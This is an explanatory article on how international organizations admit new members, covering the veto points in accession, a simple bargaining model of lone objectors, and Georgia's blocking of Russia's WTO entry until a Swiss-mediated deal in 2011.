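# Incumbent vetoes and politicized admission decisions in international organizations

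## How states are admitted to international organizations

From 2006 until 2011 Georgia, already a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), held up Russia's entry because of a dispute between them over trade and two breakaway Georgian regions.

An international organization is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, to do a job together, such as keeping trade open or inspecting nuclear plants. The founders join by signing the treaty. A state that seeks to join later is an applicant, and most organizations admit it only if the incumbents, the existing members that take part in the decision, agree. This process is called accession. It makes sense to give incumbents a say, because a new member will vote on the budget, may see confidential information, and, in a military alliance, may need the others to fight for it. But an incumbent can also withhold its agreement to get its way in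 an unrelated dispute, meaning one with the applicant that has no bearing on the organization's conditions of membership. Whether one incumbent can do this alone depends on how many decisions an accession involves and how many incumbents must agree to each.

### From application to membership

A full accession consists of application, examination, negotiation of terms, decision and ratification, though some organizations skip one or two of these stages. A veto point is any step at which one member can stop the process, and an accession can have several.

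Governments usually apply by letter. A government that wants to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and promotes civil nuclear energy, writes to the Director General, and the IAEA's guide for applicants includes a model text. At the WTO, the incumbents must then set up a working party, the committee that examines the applicant, so they can block an application before anyone reviews the applicant's tariffs. Iran applied in 1996. Years later the request was still deadlocked, according to WTO minutes, and Turkey's delegate asked the members to treat it on its own merits, "independent of other considerations". The members agreed to create the working party only in May 2005, nine years after Iran applied, according to an account of the meeting published by Scoop.

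Some organizations examine applicants much more closely than others. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, only has to determine that the applicant is able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that coordinate their limits on missile exports, sends teams from four of its partner countries to the applicant's capital, according to MTCR's *Membership*. A WTO applicant submits a long memorandum on its trade and legal systems and then answers rounds of written questions.

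The WTO differs most from the other organizations in how it negotiates with applicants. A fact sheet by FES Geneva (2009), the Geneva office of a German political foundation, describes two sets of talks. In the multilateral talks, the working party as a whole deals with the applicant's compliance with WTO rules, while in the bilateral talks, each interested member bargains separately with the applicant over market access. NATO also holds accession talks, but they mostly confirm that the applicant accepts obligations that are already fixed. Finland and Sweden finished theirs on 4 July 2022, less than seven weeks after applying, and the allies signed the accession protocols the next day. The IAEA has no negotiation stage.

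After the admission decision, every applicant must ratify the treaty, which means formally accepting it under its own law, or do something similar. In some organizations the incumbents must ratify too, so a member that has agreed to invite an applicant can still keep it out by not ratifying. NATO's accession protocols in effect amend its founding treaty, so every ally has to accept them. NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024) notes that this takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate in the United States and no formal parliamentary vote in the United Kingdom. Finland and Sweden had moved through the process together until ratification, but Finland became a member on 4 April 2023 and Sweden only on 7 March 2024. Sweden spent those eleven months waiting for the last allies to ratify.

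This process can take a long time even when nobody is obstructing it. Hussain (2012) reported in *The accession process* that completed WTO accessions had taken from two years and ten months to fifteen years and five months. Delay alone is therefore poor evidence of a politically motivated block, since the applicant may just have a lot of law to rewrite.

### Who decides, and by what vote

The founding texts differ widely on how to decide admission. The table gives the rule in each text and shows who can single-handedly block an applicant under that rule.

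| Organization | Text | Rule for admission | Who can block alone, on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | North Atlantic Treaty, Article 10 | Unanimous agreement to invite; every ally then accepts the accession protocol | Any member |
| European Union (EU) | Treaty on European Union, Article 49 | Unanimous vote of the Council, with the consent of the European Parliament; every member state then ratifies the accession treaty | Any member |
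| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | OECD Convention, Article 16 | Unanimous decision of the Council, which may unanimously allow a member to abstain | Any member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Initial Elements, section VIII | Consensus | Any member |
| MTCR | No treaty; the partners' stated practice | Consensus | Any member |
| United Nations (UN) | UN Charter, Article 4, with Articles 18 and 27 | Recommendation by the Security Council (nine of fifteen votes, subject to the permanent members' veto), then two-thirds of the General Assembly members present and voting | The five permanent members of the Security Council |
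| IAEA | IAEA Statute, Article IV.B, with Articles V.C and VI.E | Recommendation by the Board of Governors, then approval by the General Conference, each by a majority of those present and voting | Nobody |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Chicago Convention, Articles 92 and 93 | UN members join by notification; for other states, UN approval and four-fifths of the Assembly, plus the assent of any state that the applicant invaded or attacked in the Second World War | For UN members, nobody; for others, any such state, besides whatever veto applies within the UN |
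| WTO | Marrakesh Agreement, Article XII:2 | Two-thirds of all members approve the terms | Nobody |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles VIII and XX | Any state may accede by its own act; no vote | Nobody |

Unanimity requires every member to agree, whereas under consensus a decision passes without a vote if no member objects, even if some are silent or absent. The difference hardly matters to an incumbent determined to block admission, and organizations do not always distinguish between them. NATO's published treaty text requires "unanimous agreement", but the alliance describes its enlargement decisions as consensus among all allies. The OECD is often called a consensus organization, but its convention requires a unanimous decision on admission.

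EU member states decide unanimously on a country's admission and on many earlier steps, such as opening and closing each chapter of the negotiations.

Export-control groups give incumbents the most discretion over admission. In these groups, supplier countries agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control, and each government applies the controls under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and covers conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses, is open to any state that meets its criteria. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) lists factors that members consider "inter alia" (among other things), so a member can add a consideration of its own without breaking any rule. The listed factors include whether the applicant exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it follows the other non-proliferation agreements and whether its export controls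 work. The partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) use even looser wording, listing what they "tend to consider". According to the MTCR, it has 35 partners and imposes no legally binding obligations on them, so a rejected applicant has no treaty right to invoke.

The Missile Technology Control Regime admits members by consensus, so one member can block an application. India had followed the regime's guidelines voluntarily since 2008 and applied formally in June 2015, but Italy blocked the consensus on its application that October. The regime admitted India in June 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Nine other countries also applied in 2015, and none got in that year. In a separate paper, *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, the association suggests a majority or two-thirds vote for some decisions, on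 the ground that consensus lets one state hold up new members "for political reasons".

The UN and the IAEA both require applicants to get through a small council and then a large assembly, but they differ in whether a single state can block admission. Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out, and the International Court of Justice held in 1948 that this list of conditions is exhaustive. Admission also requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where only the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have vetoes. No state has a veto under the IAEA's Statute. If all 35 governors vote, a state that wants to keep an applicant out needs seventeen others to vote with it, and if it loses on the board, it needs at least half of the votes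 in the General Conference.

ICAO, which sets technical standards for civil aviation, has an unusual admission rule. Its founders negotiated the Chicago Convention in 1944, during the Second World War. Under Article 93, states outside the groups that could join freely need a four-fifths vote of the Assembly and the assent of any state they invaded or attacked during that war. The drafters thus deliberately allowed disputes between particular countries to affect admission, but they limited this veto to the states that had been attacked. It does not apply to UN members, which join under Article 92 by notifying the United States government. Because nearly every state now belongs to the UN, the clause has little practical effect.

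Open accession removes the admission decision altogether. Any state can join the Chemical Weapons Convention by depositing a document of accession with the UN Secretary-General. Thirty days later, the convention binds the state, which automatically becomes a member of the OPCW, the body that carries out inspections. An incumbent with a grievance cannot block a state from joining. Incumbents also cannot screen out a state they expect to cheat, and have to rely on inspection once it has joined. Open accession therefore suits a ban that every state ought to accept much better than an alliance or a club that shares secrets.

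### A veto that is not in the treaty

Under the WTO's formal rules, no single member can block an applicant. Article XII of its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement, lets any state or self-governing customs territory join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO" (reprinted in WTO Secretariat, *WTO provisions on accession*, 2012). The Ministerial Conference approves those terms by a two-thirds majority of the members. Between its meetings, the General Council, in which every member has a seat, acts in its place. With today's 166 members, approval takes 111 votes, so a member that wanted to defeat an applicant would need 55 others to join it.

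DW's *Home stretch* (2011) reported, in covering Russia's WTO application, that any member state could veto an application. The WTO's *Accessions* page similarly states that "all WTO members must agree on the terms". Both accurately describe what happens in practice.

In August 1995, the WTO's first year, members approved Ecuador's accession by vote. That November, the WTO decided that the General Council would first seek consensus on accessions and vote only if it could not reach one. Any member could still ask for a vote. A member with a problem needed to attend, since the others would take its absence to mean that it had no objection. The two-thirds rule remains as a fallback, but members have rarely used it since. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025), a paper by a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, lists the Ecuador decision among the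 few that members have taken by vote in thirty years. *WTO Accessions*, a page by the US trade office, says that approval is by consensus "notwithstanding that there are provisions in the WTO Agreement for voting on accessions".

Van den Bossche explains that members prefer consensus to voting because it gives small countries the same voice as large ones and because members are more likely to comply with a decision that none of them opposed. Self-interest presumably plays a part too, since a government that helps to outvote Georgia this year makes it easier for others to outvote that government next year. Members were originally expected to block a decision only where a vital national interest was at stake, but this was not a rule, and a formal objection prevents consensus whatever the reason behind it.

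Before the General Council considers an accession, the working party must adopt a report and a draft of the terms, also by consensus. Georgia blocked Russia at this stage. *Russia is finalising negotiations with the WTO* (2011), published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, explains that the working party had to meet formally to finish the report, that Georgia's veto prevented such a meeting, and that only a formally approved document could go on to the two-thirds vote. Russia might have won that vote easily, but it could not get that far.

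The working party's role has little basis in law. Article XII, which governs accession, does not mention working parties. The procedure comes from a document that the WTO Secretariat drew up in 1995, based on earlier practice. Hussain notes that members agreed not to submit it for formal endorsement, so that it would serve as a practical guide. Members' power to veto an admission in the working party therefore comes from the custom of deciding by consensus.

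It is unsettled whether WTO members could stop deciding accessions by consensus. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) reviewed the current proposals and found that all of them affirm consensus, including those that would qualify it or work around it. Australia maintains that members can already lawfully vote when consensus fails, without any amendment. The African Group and India, among others, defend consensus without qualification. Changing the consensus rule itself would require every member's agreement, whereas a vote on a particular accession requires only enough members willing to hold one. For most of the WTO's history too few members have been willing, and the wording of Article XII cannot change that.

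The other majority rules in the table also protect an applicant only if members are willing to use them and no earlier step requires unanimity.

### Why a member objects

So far the rules settle who can block. They do not settle whether a block is an abuse, and for that the reason matters.

An incumbent may object because the applicant fails a condition of membership, such as having adequate export controls or independent courts. Examination is meant to find such failures, and a lone objector may be the only member that has read the application properly.

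A member may also believe that an applicant meets the formal conditions but would harm the organization's work. Members of an alliance might doubt that they could defend a newcomer with a long exposed border, or a group that shares intelligence might fear leaks. The export-control groups include this kind of judgement in their criteria. The MTCR's partners consider whether a new member would strengthen international non-proliferation efforts, and the Wassenaar factors are meant to indicate the applicant's ability to contribute. Such objections still concern the organization's work, though they are harder to check than a failure to meet a formal condition.

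An incumbent may also block an applicant because the accession is its best available leverage in an unrelated dispute. Press reports tied Italy's block on India to India's detention of two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen, a matter unrelated to missile exports.

In practice these motives are mixed, and an objector has an incentive to present an unrelated dispute as the applicant's failure to meet a membership condition. Under consensus, it doesn't have to give a reason at all. At the WTO a formal objection is enough, though several of the proposals that Naidu reviewed would require objectors to give reasons. Without such a requirement, outsiders have to infer the motive. One rough test is whether an incumbent with no stake in the dispute would raise the same objection. Another is what would make the objector withdraw it. If a concession to that one country would be enough,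 with no change in the applicant's fitness for membership, the dispute is probably unrelated to the membership conditions.

Some cases are hard to classify with the test. In April 2008 NATO's leaders invited Albania and Croatia to begin accession talks. They told a third applicant, then known as the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, that it would be invited once it had settled a dispute over its name with Greece, which has a region called Macedonia. The dispute appears unrelated to NATO membership. A country's name does not affect its army, Greece was the only ally with a stake in the matter, and by promising an invitation once the dispute was settled, the allies all but conceded that the applicant was otherwise acceptable.

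But NATO's 1995 study on enlargement requires applicants to commit to resolving conflicts peacefully, and it lists good-neighbourly relations among the aims of enlargement. Greece could argue that an ally should not have to promise to defend a neighbour whose name, in its view, implied a claim on Greek land, and that admitting a country with an open quarrel would weaken an alliance that works by consensus. This argument has some force, but the study requires only a commitment to resolve disputes peacefully, which an applicant can make while still disagreeing with Greece. On balance, the name dispute seems unrelated to membership, though Greece's argument is respectable and a reader who considers good-neighbourly relations part of an alliance's business could fairly disagree.

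Whether a condition was on the published list also does not show whether it reflects the alliance's concerns or one member's quarrel. In 2010 the allies told Bosnia and Herzegovina that its preparatory programme could not start until it had resolved the question of its immovable defence property, which they wanted registered to the state. No general criterion mentions property registers, but the demand concerned the applicant's own defence arrangements, which are plainly the alliance's concern. The name dispute began as one member's quarrel but became an official condition set by the whole alliance. When the allies invited the government in Skopje to accession talks in 2018, after it had reached an agreement with Athens, they required it to implement that agreement fully before it could complete its accession.

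## What a single objecting member can gain

An incumbent that blocks an applicant over an unrelated dispute is in effect offering its consent for sale, and the price is a concession in the dispute. Whether the sale goes through depends on four quantities:

- *V* is the applicant's gain from entry.
- *c* is the cost to the applicant of the concession demanded.
- *b* is the worth of that concession to the incumbent that objects (the objector, for short).
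- *k* is the objector's cost of standing alone. It includes its partners' irritation, the favours they may withhold later, and anything the objector itself would have gained from having the applicant inside.

The objector moves first and blocks if it expects *b* to exceed *k*. The applicant then either accepts the objector's terms or stays out, and it accepts if *V* exceeds *c*.

Suppose a country applies to join a trade organization, and one member wants a stretch of fishing water that both countries claim and the applicant controls. Membership is worth *V* = 100 to the applicant. The water is worth *c* = 30 to the applicant and *b* = 20 to the objector, which loses *k* = 5 by quarreling with its partners if it blocks the application. The objector blocks because the water is worth more to it than it loses in the quarrel, and the applicant hands over the water because membership is worth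 more to it than the water. The concession destroys 10 units of value, since the water was worth 10 more to the applicant than to the objector, and the quarrel uses up another 5.

| Outcome | Applicant | Objector | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The demand costs 30 and the applicant concedes | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| The demand costs 120 and the applicant refuses | 0 | −5 | −5 |

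A wasteful concession can go through because neither of the two conditions compares *b* with *c*. In an ordinary sale, the objector would not buy the water, because it values the water at 20 and would have to offer at least 30. The veto lets it get the water in exchange for its consent, which leaves it only 5 worse off. It can also demand more than the fishing water. Whatever the merits of the dispute, the applicant will accept any demand that takes less from it than the 100 it gains from membership. A veto therefore becomes more valuable as membership does.

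The last row of the table shows what happens if the objector asks for too much. Suppose it also demands that the applicant publicly declare that the water was never its own, which raises *c* to 120. The applicant would now rather stay out. The objector gets nothing and has spent 5, so it would not have made the demand if it had foreseen the refusal.

Rewording the agreement can rescue the bargain. If the two governments drop the declaration and agree only on who may fish where, *c* falls back to 30. If the objector mainly wanted the fish, *b* stays close to 20 and the deal goes through. The Swiss compromise that let Russia into the WTO worked this way, settling how to monitor trade without settling where the border lay. Rewording would fail if the objector's government mainly wanted the declaration, because any wording that spared the applicant would make the concession worthless to the objector.

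### Linkage with and without a veto

In negotiation research, issue linkage means tying two separate questions together and settling them jointly. It has a bad name in accession disputes, but it can be useful. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkage proposals of their time seemed to come from countries trying to extend a veto or dominant position in one area to others. They added a second rationale based on ordinary exchange, in which linking issues can let countries complete deals that leave both better off. *Multi-Issue Bargaining and Linked Agendas* models two countries bargaining over two issues, and its key concept is "comparative interest", by analogy with comparative advantage in trade. Roughly, a country does well to give way on the issue that matters relatively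 less to it in return for getting its way on the other.

In the fishing example, if the water were worth 10 to the applicant and 20 to the objector, the two could trade without any veto. The objector could pay 15, and each side would be 5 better off. With a veto, the objector gets the same water without paying. The water goes to the country that values it more in either case, so the veto changes only whether the objector pays for it. If the water is instead worth 30 to the applicant and 20 to the objector, the transfer happens only because of the veto.

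Most of the systematic evidence on what incumbents extract comes from disputes over trade and money, which do bear on membership, and it is the best evidence available on the mechanism. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, argues that WTO members join an applicant's working party to have the option of delaying its entry or extracting concessions. He tests this on the composition of working parties since 1968, when the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, ran the process. He expects a member to join if its trade with the applicant makes up a large share of its income, unless the two already have a preferential trade agreement. He also expects it to join if the two countries export similar goods to similar markets, but to be less likely to join if they share trade agreements with large third countries.

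This test measures who takes a seat, so it bears more on whether members want leverage than on whether they use it. A member with a lot of trade at stake would also have innocent reasons to want a seat. In the model, an export competitor profits from every year that the applicant stays outside, so its *k* may be below zero, and the applicant has to offer it more than the delay is worth to the competitor.

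Applicants have little to bargain with. Pelc (2011) argues in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* that accession talks suspend reciprocity, the exchange of concessions that ordinary trade rounds rely on. The incumbents' export interests then determine the terms, and middle-income applicants make the largest concessions.

In *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement*, Schneider asks why the EU has kept growing even though enlargement needs every member's approval and always hurts some members relative to others. She argues that the relative losers delay the talks until somebody compensates them. Sometimes the applicant does so by accepting reduced rights for a time. Before Spain joined in 1986, it had some 17,000 fishing boats, more than all the members together, and France and Ireland made clear they would delay its accession until they had protection.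 Spain rejected a transitional limit in 1984 but later agreed to wait seven to ten years for full integration into the common fisheries policy. A time limit lowers *c* much as rewording does, because the newcomer is only temporarily worse off.

In other cases, the incumbents that want the enlargement compensate the objector. Greece, itself a recent member, declined to approve the accession of Spain and Portugal until it had an offer that largely secured its own regional aid. Germany, which expected to gain from the two accessions, agreed to contribute more to the common budget, and the resulting Mediterranean programmes favoured Greece. The most an objector can obtain is therefore the applicant's gain plus whatever the other members would give up to admit the applicant, which is more than the simple model implies.

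Schneider's data cover all five enlargement rounds up to 2004 and three policy fields: the movement of workers, farm policy and structural aid. Applicants whose entry set off a distributional conflict were less likely to be admitted with full rights and much more likely to get limited ones. Limits were less likely when incumbents were willing to bear some of the cost. Her earlier article, *Enlargement processes and distributional conflicts* (2007), argues that such discrimination is what allows a mixed group of states to expand, because it moves part of the newcomers' gain to the members that would otherwise lose.

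Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, adds that politically weak members do poorly in the EU's routine bargaining over money but can raise their share by threatening to block an enlargement. This leverage matters in disputes unrelated to admission, where the objector is often the weaker country and has few other ways to influence its opponent.

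France and Ireland asked for protection against a loss that Spain's entry would have caused them. But a unanimity rule does not limit a member to seeking compensation for its losses, and their vetoes would have been just as effective if they had wanted something unrelated to fishing.

### Waiting, bluffing and queueing

In the simple model, the two sides settle at once or not at all. In practice they often wait, each hoping the other will give in first. Suppose the applicant loses 10 for each year it stays outside, and the objector loses 5 for each year it objects. Conceding would lose the applicant 30 and gain the objector 20. After three years, the applicant has lost as much by waiting as it would have by conceding, while the objector has lost 15 and would still gain 5 overall if the applicant conceded. An applicant that expects the objector to last that long should concede on the first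 day, so an objector gains a lot from looking patient.

*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) shows in a formal model that costly delay can improve a decision by making negotiators more forthcoming with what they know. In the model, a deadline can lead the parties to stall and start conceding again only at the end, or it can produce a deadlock in which concessions stop for good. In laboratory experiments, *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations* (Sung, 2007) found significant delays in some bargaining games with veto players, whose agreement every deal needed, but none in games where some participants merely had several votes. Sung recommends enforceable deadlines.

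Neither side knows the other's payoffs, either. The objector may not know whether the applicant would lose 30 or 120 by meeting its demand. With *b* = 20 and *k* = 5, objecting is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above one in four. At a chance of 30%, a rational objector therefore goes ahead with a block that will probably fail and will probably keep the applicant out. Long deadlocks should be expected when the objector has little to lose by objecting, and they don't prove that it has miscalculated.

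The applicant knows just as little about the objector, so the objector can gain by refusing. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study a proposer who can make two offers to two voters, each of whom privately knows how well it would do if the talks broke down. If the proposer needs both votes, a voter who rejects the first offer seems hard to satisfy and gets a better second offer, but if one vote is enough, that voter tends to be left out of the deal. Under unanimity, the proposer therefore has to offer more for votes, partly because voters can gain by rejecting offers they would be content to accept.

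Additional objectors make agreement harder to reach. Economists call this the holdout problem, and the usual illustration is a railway that has to buy every plot along its route, so each owner can demand far more than the land is worth. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, model it as the division of a fixed sum. Before each round, every player may announce a minimum that it must receive. The announcement binds with a certain probability, and otherwise the player is free to back down. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in which every player announces the most extreme demand it can and hopes that all the others back down. If each announcement has a 50% chance of binding, half of the rounds in this equilibrium end without a deal when there are three players, and about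 99% do when there are ten.

Requiring agreement from all but one of the players eliminates the delay in this model, because the proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so the players compete to demand less. The result depends partly on the model's assumptions that everyone knows everyone's position and that only money is at stake. But the reasoning behind it, that a member cannot hold out for much if the others can do without it, seems to hold well beyond the model.

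Suppose membership is worth 100 to an applicant, and three incumbents each demand a concession that the applicant values at 40. The applicant would accept any one of these demands alone, but not all three together, because they total 120. If the demands come one after another, however, the applicant may concede the first 40, treat it as gone, find that entry is still worth more than the next 40, and end up giving 120 for a membership worth 100. An applicant that expects further demands therefore has reason to refuse the first objector too. In North Macedonia's bid to join the EU, Bulgaria raised its own demands in 2020, after the 2018 agreement with Greece had removed an obstacle that had lasted almost fifteen years. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, counts more than 150 points in EU accession negotiations at which a member could use a veto.

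One member can also object repeatedly during the same accession. *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) describes how Hungary's new government, elected in the spring of 2026, dropped the country's veto on Ukraine's EU talks that June after winning recognition of its concerns about the Hungarian minority in Ukraine. Two weeks later, renewed Hungarian resistance forced the EU to cut the next step from five groups of negotiating chapters to two, according to *EU scales back Ukraine's accession plans due to Hungarian resistance* (Euronews, 2026). In October, Hungary unblocked half of the remaining talks after Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, but refused to unblock the rest (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*). Respect for minorities is one of the EU's own membership conditions, so this is not a clear case of an unrelated dispute. But it shows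 how an accession with many veto points lets a member give its consent in stages, in exchange for concessions.

Making concessions in stages also addresses a problem of trust. The objector loses its veto over the accession on the day the applicant joins, and the new member gains a vote and, in some organizations, a veto. Objectors therefore have little reason to rely on a promise to concede later. They want the concession before entry, preferably in a form that is hard to undo, such as a constitutional amendment or a ratified treaty. The applicant, in turn, worries that if it concedes before the last veto point, the objector can still ask for more.

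### Home audiences and silent allies

Some governments gain more from objecting than from the concession they demand. *Hungary, Ukraine and the EU*, a commentary written before the 2026 election by the Stockholm research centre SCEEUS, noted that Ukraine's accession had become central to Hungarian state propaganda. If blocking wins votes at home, *k* is negative, and the objector will lift its veto only for a concession worth more than those votes. In the fishing example, a government that gained 25 at home from blocking would turn down a concession worth 20, and no rewording aimed at the applicant's costs would change that. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling described a second effect of public vows. A negotiator who has stirred up opinion at home can truthfully say that it cannot give way.

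Other incumbents may also prefer that the applicant wait, and let the objector take the blame. When Hungary alone formally vetoed the faster timetable for Ukraine in June 2026, several other members were also unhappy with the pace but kept in the background, according to sources quoted by Papp (2026) in *Először vétózott a Tisza-kormány az Európai Unióban, de voltak azért csendestársai*. Silent allies make it easier to object alone, because they complain only half-heartedly about the veto. They also make the applicant's concessions to the open objector less useful, since another objector may then come forward. Brors (2026), in *Viktor Orbans veto borta*, similarly wrote that October that the old veto had gone but many others still wanted to stop Ukraine's entry.

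Members that want the applicant admitted can raise *k* or pay the objector. The EU may have done both, with no payment from Ukraine, in December 2023, when Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was blocking the start of Ukraine's accession talks. He gave way by leaving the room while the other leaders approved the talks, as Euronews (2025) recalled. That month the EU released more than €10 billion that it had been withholding from Hungary, according to CEPA's *The EU's Ukraine Package Will Be Pushed Through*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, which warned that other members might copy the tactic. The European Commission said it released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) nevertheless treats the release as a payoff, while Müller (2025), in *Vetoes from illiberal member states threaten the EU*, cites the episode as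 proof that forceful pressure from key members works. Both readings could be right, since pressure and money each give an objector a reason to stop.

How far the others can raise *k* depends on whether they can do without the objector. *Veto Power* (Slapin 2011) examines the talks that led to the EU's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 and finds that the power to veto explained the results better than the size of the member states did. Small states that were sceptical of integration got their way most often. In the book's formal model, a veto gives a member leverage only if the others cannot credibly threaten to exclude it and it would lose a lot by leaving. In a loose organization whose members could quickly regroup without the objector, a lone objector should be able to extract much less.

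### The case for the veto

The classic argument for unanimity is that it stops a majority from imposing losses on others. Suppose four incumbents would each gain 10 from a new member and a fifth would lose 25. Under majority rule, the applicant is admitted and the fifth member bears its loss. Under unanimity, the four have to compensate the fifth, which they can do out of their combined gain of 40. In the 1960s, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock framed the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between such imposed losses, which fall as the required majority rises, and the costs of reaching a decision, which rise with it. Miettinen and Vanberg present their model as an account of only the costs of reaching a decision. They also cite earlier work in which waiting is sometimes worthwhile, so majorities settle too early and unanimity does better.

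Hungary had a stake of this kind in Ukraine's application. It received about €25 billion in EU regional and farm funds between 2014 and 2020, and Ukraine's entry could divert part of such funding, as The Parliament Magazine's *How Orbán holds EU enlargement hostage* points out. An unrelated dispute fits the argument less well because the applicant's entry does not cause the grievance, though it may aggravate it. Once admitted, the applicant can vote against the incumbent and perhaps block it in turn, so an incumbent that fears this is defending itself against a real harm from admission.

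*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, from the political science blog The Loop, argues that veto rights and exit clauses give weaker states the confidence to join organizations that stronger states would otherwise dominate. This is a good reason to let members block decisions that could seriously harm them, but a weaker one for letting them block at each of 150 steps in another state's accession.

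*Accession Rules for International Institutions* (Schneider and Urpelainen 2012) offers a defence of unanimity. It accepts that the rule lets weak members "blackmail" powerful ones into side payments, and asks why powerful states agree to it so often. In its model, the applicant does not know how much reform the most demanding incumbent will insist on. If membership is valuable enough, the applicant reforms more than it otherwise would to avoid a veto, which benefits every member. An earlier version of the paper (2009) describes these predictions as consistent with how the WTO, the EU and NATO have grown. But the argument works only for demands that improve the applicant as a member, such as cleaning up its courts, and not for concessions that help a single neighbour, such as giving up fishing water.

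A veto may also push two governments to settle a quarrel that they would otherwise leave unresolved. A large applicant can ignore a small neighbour for decades, and its application may be the first time it needs anything from that neighbour. If the quarrel has reduced trade or security for both sides, ending it can create more value than the concession destroys. How often this happens is a historical question. In the model, it happens only if the applicant would rather meet the demand than stay out. When *c* is above *V*, the old dispute remains and the veto adds a second one over membership.

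## Georgia and Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization

Russia applied to join the GATT in June 1993, according to the US Trade Representative's page *Russian Federation*. The WTO took over the application when it replaced the GATT in 1995. Georgia, a much smaller neighbour, joined before Russia, on 14 June 2000, according to the WTO, and from then on had a say in Russia's entry.

By that time Georgia had lost control of two regions on the Russian border. Abkhazia, on the Black Sea coast, and South Ossetia, in the mountains to the east, had broken away in wars in the early 1990s. Goods from Russia could therefore enter Georgia through them without passing Georgian customs.

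### From consent to veto

Georgia at first agreed to Russia's entry, and on 28 May 2004 the two governments signed a protocol that closed their bilateral market-access talks. Then, in the spring of 2006, Russia banned Georgian wine and mineral water, officially on health grounds. De Waal (2011) recalls in *Wine, Women, and the WTO* that Russia had been buying almost 90% of Georgia's wine, around 52 million bottles in 2005, and that the wine region of Kakheti fell into poverty after the ban. De Waal dismisses the health grounds as an excuse, because Russia kept importing fake products from countries with which it had no quarrel.

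That July Georgia said it wanted to renegotiate the 2004 deal, which it accused Russia of violating, according to The Moscow Times' *Georgia Says It Wants to Review Its WTO Deal*. In September Georgia briefly detained four Russian officers as spies, and Russia cut transport and postal links. In October Georgia wrote to the chairman of the working party on Russia's accession that it could not hold any meeting in the near future, as Dawn's *Georgia moves to block Russia's WTO path* reported.

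The ban may have been partly a response to Georgian obstruction of Russia's accession, as well as a cause of it. In March 2006, when Russia was only threatening a ban, a Georgian foreign ministry official speculated that the threat might be linked to Georgia's stance on Russian accession, according to Civil Georgia, a Tbilisi news site.

Georgia's demands soon shifted from wine to border control. By November 2006 it wanted Russia to stop trading with Abkhazia and South Ossetia and to send all goods through checkpoints run by Georgia's central government, according to CACI Analyst's *Georgia Threatens to Block Russia's WTO Entry if Trade Agreement Not Reached* (2006). Its main demand then became the posting of Georgian officers at two crossings, the Psou river on the Abkhaz coast and the Roki Tunnel into South Ossetia. In February 2008 Georgian officials suggested that Russia was ready to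 agree, but Moscow replied that nothing was final. Russia then dropped its economic sanctions against Abkhazia. On 28 April Georgia halted the talks and demanded that Russia reverse its decision to build closer ties with both regions, according to Tashkevich's *Georgia blocks Russia WTO membership talks*.

In August 2008 the two countries fought a five-day war. Russia defeated Georgia's forces, recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and stationed troops in both. Diplomatic relations ended, and Switzerland began to represent each government's interests in the other's country. The accession talks resumed only in 2010. That December Switzerland agreed to both governments' request to mediate, according to the Swiss government's *Successful mediation between Russia and Georgia by Switzerland* (2011).

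The mediated talks began in March 2011 and nearly failed. On 8 October Georgia's negotiator, Sergi Kapanadze, announced that they had collapsed. He blamed Russia's refusal to let Georgia have information about trade in the two regions, according to The Moscow Times' *No Breakthrough in Georgian WTO Talks* (2011). Another round on 20 October also ended without agreement. A week later Georgia accepted a new Swiss text, which Kapanadze called final in The Moscow Times' *Georgians Accept Swiss WTO Proposal* (2011). Switzerland's president, Micheline Calmy-Rey, travelled to both countries at the end of the month to settle the remaining differences. Russia accepted the text on 2 November, and the two governments signed it in Geneva on 9 November. The working party could then meet formally again, and it adopted its report the next day. The WTO approved Russia's entry on 16 December, and Russia became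 a member on 22 August 2012.

### Trade or territory

The dispute over the crossings was hard to settle because a customs post marks the edge of a state's territory. Georgian officers at the Psou river would have implied that Abkhazia was part of Georgia, while having Russian officers deal only with Abkhaz ones would have implied that it was a separate country. Before the war, Russia might have accepted Georgian officers there despite some political damage. After it recognised the two regions, accepting the officers would have contradicted its official position.

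By October 2011 Georgia had given up on posting its own officers and was asking for international ones on the same stretches of border. According to OSW, Russia refused those too because it did not want to acknowledge Georgian sovereignty over the regions. Accepting monitors at Georgia's request would presumably have implied that Georgia had a right to know what crossed the border. Russia instead offered to publish figures on the goods moving through the two regions and to lift part of its ban on Georgian wine and mineral water.

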